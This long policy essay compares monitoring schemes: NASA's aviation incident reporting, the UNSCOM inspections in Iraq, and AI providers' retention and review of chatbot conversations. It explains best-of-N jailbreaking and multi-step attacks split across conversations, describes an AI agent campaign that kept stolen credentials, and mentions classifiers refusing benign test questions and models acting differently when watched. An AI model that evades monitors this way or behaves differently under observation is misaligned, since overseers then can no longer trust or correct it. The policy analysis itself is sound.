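On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

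The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by inviting people to report incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976. It works as follows:

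1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the sender to clarify it. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
3. NASA removes identifying details, returns the dated strip to the sender and keeps no copy of it. The anonymised report can then go into a public database.
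4. If the FAA later finds out about the incident in another way and takes action, the sender can produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it normally waives the fine or suspension.

Federal rules forbid the FAA from using the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. To qualify for the waiver, the person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not show a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

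The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot who smuggles drugs can't get immunity by reporting it to NASA. NASA sends accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, all with the sender's name attached. These exceptions do little harm to reporting because they are narrow and people know about them before they write.

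NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,000 a month in recent years, for a total of more than two million since 1976. This growth is strong evidence that people are willing to use the system, but it doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous. The waiver gives people a personal reason to report, and airlines now forward many reports from their own programmes. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. The number of flags has the same limitation, but investigators can still learn from an individual report about a hazard they had missed.

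A calculation with invented figures shows why protection matters so much. Suppose a pilot values the satisfaction of reporting a mistake at $50, and a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay. Considering only these amounts, the pilot will report if the chance of being suspended for it is below 50/20,000, or 0.25%. A regulator that suspended one in every hundred people who reported would give this pilot good reason to keep quiet. It would also lose the other ninety-nine reports if their writers made the same calculation.

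Similar limits apply to data from the aircraft. Airlines can run FAA-approved programmes that collect data from routine flights to find hazards such as unstable landings. The FAA may not use that data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Another rule bars the FAA from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences. In the European Union, a 2014 regulation protects people who report incidents, with exceptions for wilful misconduct and very serious negligence.

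Pilots also worry about how people outside the FAA might use recordings. In April 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 went into a steep dive over Michigan before the crew recovered and landed safely. Investigators found that 21 minutes of the 30-minute voice recording were blank. The captain told them that he usually erased the tape at the end of a flight to prevent inappropriate use of the conversations, though he could not recall doing so that time. The ban on using recordings in FAA enforcement was already in place, but it did not apply to the airline's managers or the press.

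Some airlines run reporting programmes jointly with unions and the FAA. In October 2008 American Airlines let its programme for pilots lapse because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline. The reports had been useful to both sides, but the union would not support a programme whose records it thought managers could use against its members.

This protection lets some careless pilots escape a penalty they would otherwise receive, and passengers might reasonably object to that. The main reply is that the FAA would rarely have learned of these mistakes without the reports. The FAA can also still investigate using evidence from other sources, so it gives up much less than it would by granting complete immunity.

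### Inspection equipment used for spying in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare these weapons and let inspectors check, and economic sanctions would continue until it complied. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed experts, equipment and information from governments, especially the United States.

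Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Until 1995, it denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme. To find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, UNSCOM inspectors began secretly recording Iraqi radio traffic in 1996, with help from several governments. Some of the units they listened to also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that might lead to hidden weapons could also help someone find him.

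Scott Ritter, who led UNSCOM's investigations of concealment and resigned in August 1998, said that the United States took over the eavesdropping that year and passed on only part of what it learned. If he is right, the eavesdropping officially kept its original purpose while the United States controlled the results.

In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reporter Barton Gellman described a separate operation that had less to do with UNSCOM's work. While upgrading the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, American technicians had hidden antennas in its relay stations that could intercept Iraqi military communications. The cameras were still used for arms control, but the relay stations were now also used for American espionage. According to the report, which relied on unnamed American officials and others with knowledge of the operation, the United States did not tell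 UNSCOM.

American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had worked with UNSCOM, and news organisations confirmed much of the story independently. Three points remain in dispute:

- **The aim.** Officials said that the eavesdropping was meant to help inspectors defeat Iraqi concealment, and denied using UNSCOM to undermine the government. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own ends, including to learn Saddam Hussein's movements.
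- **What UNSCOM's leaders knew.** Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for any government. UNSCOM's leaders certainly knew about their own recordings, but that doesn't show that they knew about the hidden antennas.
- **The bombing.** In December 1998 American and British aircraft attacked Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin argued that the choice of targets, many of them belonging to Saddam Hussein's security forces, drew on knowledge gained through inspections. The governments said that they were attacking Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours.

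The inspections ended for several reasons besides the spying. Iraq suspended most cooperation in August 1998 and the rest at the end of October, then resumed some of it under threat of attack. Butler reported in December that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and the inspectors left just before the bombing began. The main newspaper reports of the spying can't have caused their departure, because they appeared in the following weeks and months. Iraq had for years accused inspectors of spying, but it also had weapons secrets to protect and doubted that the United States would ever allow the sanctions to end.

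The disclosures probably mattered more to what came next. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and its accusation was now much harder to dismiss. Russia, France and China were already critical of UNSCOM. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should not expect any in return. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

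During that gap, the United States lost a source of intelligence it had relied on. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that American agencies had depended too heavily on UN inspectors and had no human sources inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes after 1998. In 2002 the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors might not have prevented that mistake, since they too had struggled to prove that Iraq had destroyed its old stocks, but without them the agencies had much less evidence to check their assumptions against.

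### When a second use costs information

Aviation reporting and the Iraq inspections suggest that monitoring which depends on cooperation loses information when someone can use its records against the people who supply them. How much it loses depends on how much those people can withhold. A pilot can keep a near miss secret, and a government can close a building to inspectors, but a driver can't easily avoid every number-plate camera, and asylum seekers must give their fingerprints for Eurodac. When people can't easily withhold information, a second use may be just as unfair to them without the operator losing much data, so the operator has less reason of its own to avoid it.

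Iraq is a weaker test of this than aviation. Most pilots want safer flying, but Iraq was an unwilling participant and had hidden weapons before UNSCOM began recording radio messages. Better rules on the use of inspection records could have denied Iraq a credible excuse and made it easier for the rest of the Security Council to insist on the inspectors' return, though they would not have made Iraq honest.

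Chatbot conversations fall between these cases. The company records whatever a customer types, but the customer decides what to type and can switch to a service that keeps no record. Staff who expect a lab to search their messages in leak investigations can likewise raise their doubts elsewhere. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise that someone is monitoring them.

An operator can still make exceptions for serious cases, as ASRS does for crimes and accidents. But ASRS states its exceptions in advance, and NASA no longer has most senders' names by the time anyone might want to use them for something else. UNSCOM could not give Iraq a similar assurance, because the governments that lent it equipment could also use that equipment for another purpose without telling the inspectors.

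## Keeping customer conversations to detect misuse: the 2026 retention dispute

Businesses that don't want an AI provider to keep their conversations can often sign a contract that rules it out. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider processes each prompt, returns the model's answer and stores neither. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made its most capable models an exception. Any organisation that wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 had to let Anthropic keep its prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days, even if it had a ZDR contract.

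Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners and put Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards. The retention rule also applied to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Customers with zero data retention kept it on older Claude models but had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use a new one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the rule more broadly, as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements.

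### Why Anthropic wanted more than one request at a time

With ZDR, Anthropic's classifiers had to judge each request without the ones before it. An attacker can exploit this with best-of-N jailbreaking, sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who makes 300 attempts will beat it about 95% of the time. Anyone who saw the 300 prompts together would recognise the attack, because the prompts are nearly identical.

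Other attacks consist of steps that each have an innocent explanation. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example at a briefing that Axios covered. Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

Such weak evidence can add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other customers to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker to about 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify suspending anyone. After eight questions, if each is independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561, and the probability is about 40%. A monitor that discards each question after judging it cannot combine this evidence, so its estimate stays at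 about 3 in 10,000.

Anthropic's August risk report added a second argument. A thief who obtains a customer's account or API key can use it to attack that customer's systems, staff or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks and had caught several only by comparing many requests over time. In these cases, monitoring protects the customer whose data it uses. A security researcher writing in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) considers this argument the more grounded of the two.

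Anthropic's published evidence of misuse fits the scope of the rule less well. The cases in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, none of which the rule covers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one operation that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Some attacks therefore span many requests, but customers with zero data retention can still use models capable of such attacks without Anthropic keeping a record. The best defence of the rule's narrower scope is that it limits the intrusion to the models that could do the most damage.

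### The terms at launch

On its launch page, Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose". The promise didn't rule out training classifiers on the conversations. Anthropic planned to use the data to defend against complex and novel attacks, and to identify and reduce false positives. It acknowledged that its cautious classifiers would block some harmless requests and frustrate some users, so reducing false positives also improves the product.

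Anthropic's help centre page *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave more detailed terms. Employees could read a conversation only if it had a flag for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read these conversations, and their tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. A log that reviewers could not alter recorded every access. Eligible customers could also add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had looked at their data.

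Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. But Babu reported for Reuters the next day that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy.

### Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation hold back

Some customers supported the rule from the start. Anthropic's help page quoted the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company, praising its approach.

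Microsoft was more cautious. Warren (2026) reported in The Verge on 10 June (*Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*) that the company had left Fable 5 out of the internal version of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, although it was already selling the model to customers through Copilot and its Foundry platform. According to Warren's unnamed sources, Microsoft's lawyers were still assessing the retention terms and worried mainly about customer data and confidential information. Employees could still use the other Claude models, which still had ZDR. Microsoft did not comment.

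The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models reason about unfamiliar puzzles, requires ZDR from every provider whose models it tests, because its tests lose their value if the questions reach the models' developers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Anthropic had promised not to train on the questions, but the foundation would have had to rely on that promise and on the security of Anthropic's storage.

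Anthropic had introduced retention to make a powerful model safer to release, but lost one outside check on the model's capabilities as a result. The loss was fairly small because other evaluators went ahead. They had more trouble with the classifiers that blocked their questions than with retention. Vals AI, a testing company, had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. When it counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize later gave "Fable-class" models a score of around 20% on its newest test, but doesn't specify whether that result was verified.

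### How the wording changed

Anthropic suspended access to both models after the launch and later restored it. The retention rule stayed in place, but by 26 July the company had rewritten parts of the help page and renamed it *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A "covered model" is one that Anthropic has designated as capable enough to need the rule.

No official archived copy of the June wording has turned up, so the June wording below comes from a copy on a third-party site that republishes Hacker News links. The copy was taken on 9 June, when the page showed an update within the previous 15 minutes. The later wording comes from Anthropic's own page as it stood on 26 July and 23 October. Anthropic could therefore have made the changes at any time in the seven weeks after 9 June.

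| Clause | 9 June | 26 July and 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for keeping the data | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff may read it | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated flag for "potential harm" |
| Reviewers' tools | Prevent exporting, copying and downloading | No mention |
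| Exceptions to deletion after 30 days | Safety investigations and legal duties | Automated flags and legal duties |
| Where Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse | "this class of model" | The same, and future models that are "similarly or more capable" |

All three versions include the tamper-proof access log. In October, Anthropic added an exception for organisations it had notified that they could use Fable with ZDR. It also removed both references to a technical white paper on the threats and privacy controls, which had appeared in the June and July versions.

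Anthropic may only have been clarifying its terms. "Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for the teams that deal with abuse, and "safety work" could be a plainer way to describe what they do. The launch page had already extended the rule to future models of similar or higher capability, so the help page was being updated to match. The new deletion exception also fits the two-year retention of flagged content that Reuters reported the day after the launch. Reviewers' tools may still block copying, even though Anthropic no longer promises that they do. The July version also opens with a firmer default than the June one: by default, no Anthropic personnel can read retained conversations.

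But the same changes can be read as widening the scope. "Safety work" is nearly as vague as "safety", and could cover research that has little to do with a customer's misuse. In June, Anthropic gave two conditions for human review. The July version gives one example, doesn't specify the others, and no longer requires the harm to be serious.

The change to deletion could matter most. Suppose a bank sends 100,000 prompts in a month, the classifiers flag 1% of them, and staff investigate one flag in a hundred. Under the June wording, 10 prompts would be kept beyond the 30 days, compared with up to 1,000 that could be kept under the July wording.

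The changes to the stated reason and to future models look like clarifications, but the changes to human review and deletion alter what a customer can hold Anthropic to, whatever its staff actually do. In June, an auditor could have checked whether every conversation that staff opened had either a flag for serious harm or a written request. Since July, staff could open a conversation for some other reason without necessarily breaking the stated terms.

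Customers also had little chance to notice, because the July and October versions still gave 9 June as the policy's effective date, with no note of any revision. Koops would probably not call this function creep, since the monitor still does the same basic job, but it is the quiet kind of scope drift that Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback.

### Does safety include preventing copies?

Fable 5's classifiers screen for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. At launch, Anthropic routed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It justified the distillation classifier by saying it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the developers of those models might release near-frontier abilities without safeguards.

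This is a genuine safety concern, but a company that copies Claude can also take Anthropic's customers, even if its own safeguards are excellent. The two interests overlap closely in the August risk report. As ai.rud.is explains, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the copy clearly better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. Coding ability can help an attacker, and it is also one of the main things businesses pay Anthropic for.

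The retained conversations are an obvious place to search for distillation, because nobody can recognise 10,000 transcripts as a single operation by looking at each one alone. Anthropic did not name distillation as a reason for the retention rule, but it classes distillation as a safety problem, so a promise to use the conversations only for safety would not prevent such a search.

Another Batch article, *Behold Mythos!*, objects that Anthropic has limited Fable 5's ability to help developers build technology that might compete with its own. One way to separate safety from business protection is to ask whether Anthropic would still search the logs and suspend the account if a copy had safeguards as strong as Claude's. If it would, it is at least partly protecting its business. That can be a legitimate purpose too, but under the Article 29 Working Party's approach, Anthropic would need to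 name it separately and justify how much data it requires. Customers also can't work out the limits of "safety" from the classifiers. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack.

Legal duties add another purpose for keeping conversations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to track and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act calls for continued monitoring of these models after release. These duties are harder to meet without records of how people use the model. However, neither text sets a 30-day retention period, and the GDPR still limits how long a company may keep personal data. Anthropic gave the threat of misuse as the reason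 for its rule and did not cite these duties.

### The change of course

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report, in a passage that Axios quoted, that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This is good evidence that Anthropic believed its own argument, because it was risking sales for data that it had promised not to train on. It doesn't show that Anthropic had to hold the data itself.

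Within about a week, Anthropic's largest competitor, OpenAI, declined to follow. On 19 August, it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm the next day that Anthropic was preparing something similar.

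By 2 September, Anthropic had published its plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) would let customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts while automated systems searched them for misuse. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

More than 100 customers from industries such as financial services, healthcare, law and the public sector had helped develop EFS. Anthropic also worked with a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

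Many of these customers accepted the case for monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding the data. To add a company that stores their data, they had to notify their own clients and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any flags. Stripe, which had praised the June rule, now welcomed the chance to keep its logs in its own cloud account.

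In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from such customers and writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The second claim is too strong, because the GDPR covers only personal data and doesn't ban companies from storing it. Anthropic more accurately says that regulated companies "found it difficult" to use models with retention. OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing, but Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and could hardly have done so in the two weeks after it.

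The temporary return of zero data retention (ZDR) is in tension with Anthropic's original argument. In June, Anthropic had written that detecting these threats requires keeping prompts and outputs for a time. From September, before the replacement was ready, it let some customers use the same models without that retention. It limited the concession to organisations it had approved, for their own internal business applications, and its real-time classifiers still screened every request. An approved bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but someone could steal its API key, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's stated reasons for comparing requests over time.

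### The terms in force now

The rule remains the default. As of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic decides which models to add, and it has added every new Fable and Mythos release since June. If it keeps the same threshold while its models improve, the rule will probably eventually cover most of the models customers want to buy.

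Business customers can now use the Fable models in three ways:

- Under the standard terms, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days.
- Eligible organisations can have ZDR for their internal applications for a limited time. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement.
- Eligible organisations can join the public beta of EFS, which opened in late November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

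The promise to customers who use EFS also rules out more kinds of reuse. According to Pogorelec, nobody may use their conversations to train models or classifiers, whereas the June promise ruled out only training new Claude models.

For everyone else, the limits are harder to establish. The November page doesn't repeat the promise to use the data only for safety, and refers readers to Anthropic's general privacy pages instead. Like the June page, it lists safety investigations and legal duties as the exceptions to deletion. But it links to the page on retention practices, where the October wording exempted anything the automated systems had flagged. A customer whose harmless prompt triggers a classifier can't tell from the two texts whether Anthropic will delete the prompt after 30 days.

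## Other uses of customer conversations: research, training, police and courts

Most chatbot users can't negotiate a contract as a bank can, so they accept the provider's standard terms, which let the company use the same stored conversation for many purposes. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks Claude which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, for a lesson on accidents. The teacher has switched off the setting that lets Anthropic train models on chats, but a classifier flags the conversation as a possible attempt to make poison gas.

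Once a conversation is flagged, a reviewer may read it, and Anthropic may train on it and keep it for up to two years instead of 30 days. In the February 2025 version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train on chats without permission, except flagged ones, which it could use to train models for its trust and safety team. It first separated these chats from the user's ID, though it could reconnect them to enforce its rules. The version that took effect in September 2025 kept this exception and added permission to use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research".

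The flag therefore overrides the teacher's choice, even though the teacher did nothing wrong. Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because if people could keep flagged chats out of classifier training, those planning misuse would do so. The classifier would also have fewer examples of the harmless questions it needs to learn not to flag. But the February wording already allowed Anthropic to train its classifiers, and "AI safety research" could cover experiments unrelated to catching misuse.

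Users can also give up their choice without noticing. If the teacher clicks the thumbs-up button under a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation as feedback and may train on it.

The table compares terms for consumer chats that the three companies published or confirmed between September 2025 and September 2026. Business accounts have different terms.

| Use | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) |
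|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse detection | Yes, whatever the training setting | Yes, whatever the training setting | Yes, even if the user turns off saved activity |
| Training safety classifiers | Flagged chats, even after an opt-out | Broad wording on preventing misuse | Broad wording on safety and improving services |
| Training general models | If the training setting is on | Unless the user opts out | If saved activity is on |
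| Human review | Flagged chats, and others if the training setting is on | Flagged chats, and others unless the user opts out | Some saved chats |
| Research | Aggregated or de-identified chats | Aggregated or de-identified chats | Broad wording on developing services |
| Legal disclosure | Legal demands and threats to safety | Legal demands and emergencies | Legal demands and emergencies |

Anthropic's exception for flagged chats stands out only because the company states it explicitly. The other two companies use broader wording that could permit the same thing, and their users would find that harder to notice.

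Some flagged conversations also become public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of hackers and fraudsters and includes some of their online aliases. The company also shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and other firms.

### Clio and the Economic Index

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that finds patterns across conversations without requiring analysts to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how it works:

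1. Claude reads each conversation and records attributes such as its language and length. It also writes a short summary of what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to summaries with similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters. It looks for the clusters with the smallest total squared distance between each summary and the centre of its cluster.
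3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different users.
4. Claude writes a readable title and description for each remaining cluster. It then checks these for private details, and Clio removes any that could identify someone.
5. Claude groups the clusters under broader topics, which analysts can browse.

Much of the privacy protection comes from the threshold in the third step. If it were 50 users, for example, analysts would see a cluster about planning chemistry lessons, because many teachers ask for help with that, but not a cluster about a rare disease that only three patients had discussed.

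When the researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic uses Clio to detect misuse, and found a network of automated accounts writing spam to push websites up search rankings. The individual conversations looked harmless, and only the pattern across them revealed the network. Staff also compared Clio's clusters of conversations with the classifiers' flags to find mistakes, such as flags on people who wanted advice on their own CVs.

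The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, uses the same tool to study how people use Claude for work. For the first edition, researchers matched about a million conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 37% of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical work. In about 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

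Economists need Clio's clusters to be anonymous, whereas safety staff have to trace a spam cluster back to its accounts to block them. Whether Clio protects a user's privacy therefore depends on who is using it and what else they can see. Anthropic restricts the results of safety investigations to authorised staff, and acknowledged in 2024 that someone could misuse a tool like Clio for inappropriate monitoring.

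The Index is valuable to the public because governments want to know which jobs AI is changing, and surveys rely on people remembering and admitting how they use it. The results cover only one company's customers and can't show whether anyone used Claude's answers, but Anthropic publishes the data so that other economists can examine it. The Index also does little harm to each user, because nobody makes a decision about a person based on a cluster.

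Users may still not expect their conversations to be used for research. Someone who asked Claude to rewrite a cover letter probably didn't expect to contribute to labour statistics, and someone who switched off training might reasonably think that this ruled out research too. OpenAI took a different approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than a million conversations. It left out users who had opted out of training, and classified messages automatically so that the researchers never read them. People who opt out may use chatbots differently, and leaving them out would then bias the results. For broad statistics like these, that bias seems acceptable. A company that disagrees could at least state next to the training setting that it doesn't cover research.

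### Project Lily

Other kinds of reuse do require people to read the conversations. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Their ratings help make ChatGPT less flattering and stop it from presenting itself as human.

OpenAI has confirmed part of this. It told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Its terms also let service providers see users' content to improve its models. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. It reviews conversations from users who have switched the setting on, and removes account identifiers first, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

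The rest comes from leaked documents and people involved in the work. The contractors reportedly don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include past requests, hobbies and where the person may live. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that they earn more than $50 an hour and work under instructions that often change and sometimes conflict.

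The memory summary may be the largest privacy risk, because it combines details from many conversations. A reviewer who reads one question about divorce is unlikely to know who asked it. If the summary adds that the user is a vet in a small town who breeds a rare kind of dog, the reviewer might be able to identify them with a search engine.

Project Lily is also reportedly separate from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm. A stranger can therefore read a user's conversation even if the user avoids every forbidden subject.

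When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that EU law required OpenAI to tell users this when it collected their conversations, citing a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. That case concerned an EU body, but the GDPR's notice rules are very similar to those the court applied. OpenAI can reply that its terms mention service providers. A regulator would have to decide whether ordinary users would understand this from that phrase. One person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users wouldn't imagine that people read their chats.

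### The enzyme dispute

Users also have to trust what companies say about who does not read their conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

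In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them.

Both statements may well be true. The agents were searching databases, where two groups could find the same thing independently. A leak through Clio is unlikely, since its threshold should hide a topic that only one laboratory discusses. But outsiders can't check either statement, and Anthropic's terms don't rule out what the company denies, because they allow it to train on consumer chats when the setting is on.

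An independent auditor could test the claim about access fairly easily by checking who had permission to open the Copenhagen team's conversations and who opened them. The claim about training is harder to test because the auditor would need a complete record of the model's training data and would have to search it for paraphrases of the conversations as well as exact copies.

It is also unclear who could demand such an audit. A data-protection authority can inspect how a company uses personal data, but an unpublished idea about an enzyme is not information about a person. Purpose limitation therefore does little to help the scientists, who would have to rely on their contract with Anthropic or on trade secret law. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic has explained its conduct, but no forum with access to the records has questioned it.

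### When providers contact the police

OpenAI sends some conversations to the police without waiting for a request. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer users who talked about suicide, out of respect for their privacy.

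In June 2025 this system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting. Reviewers considered both whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of them were school pupils, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026).

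OpenAI confirmed these facts about the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who had summoned its executives to Ottawa. The company's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. According to the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

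The original decision is hard to judge because two pieces of information are missing. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, and OpenAI did not answer. If they changed long before the shooting, the company had time to look again at people it had recently banned. OpenAI has also not published the conversations. In September 2026, Mother Jones printed what it said were extracts, without disclosing its sources.

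After the shooting, many Canadians expected OpenAI to do more than remove dangerous users from its product. The Logic reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. By July the province was considering legal action. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, published by the technology site BetaKit, reported that Solomon said OpenAI would review cases it had already flagged under the new standard, though the company did not specifically confirm this to the site. Such a review would let the police receive conversations that OpenAI had once read and decided not to report.

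The law professor Michael Geist opposed simply lowering the threshold and argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for making companies more open about how they handle such cases. An invented example shows the risk of flagging more people. Suppose 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million users are planning an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 810 real planners and about 90,000 other people. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 innocent people's conversations for each real planner they found, and each mistake could send police to someone's home.

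In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers.

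OpenAI is more open about government requests. The figures below are from its report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
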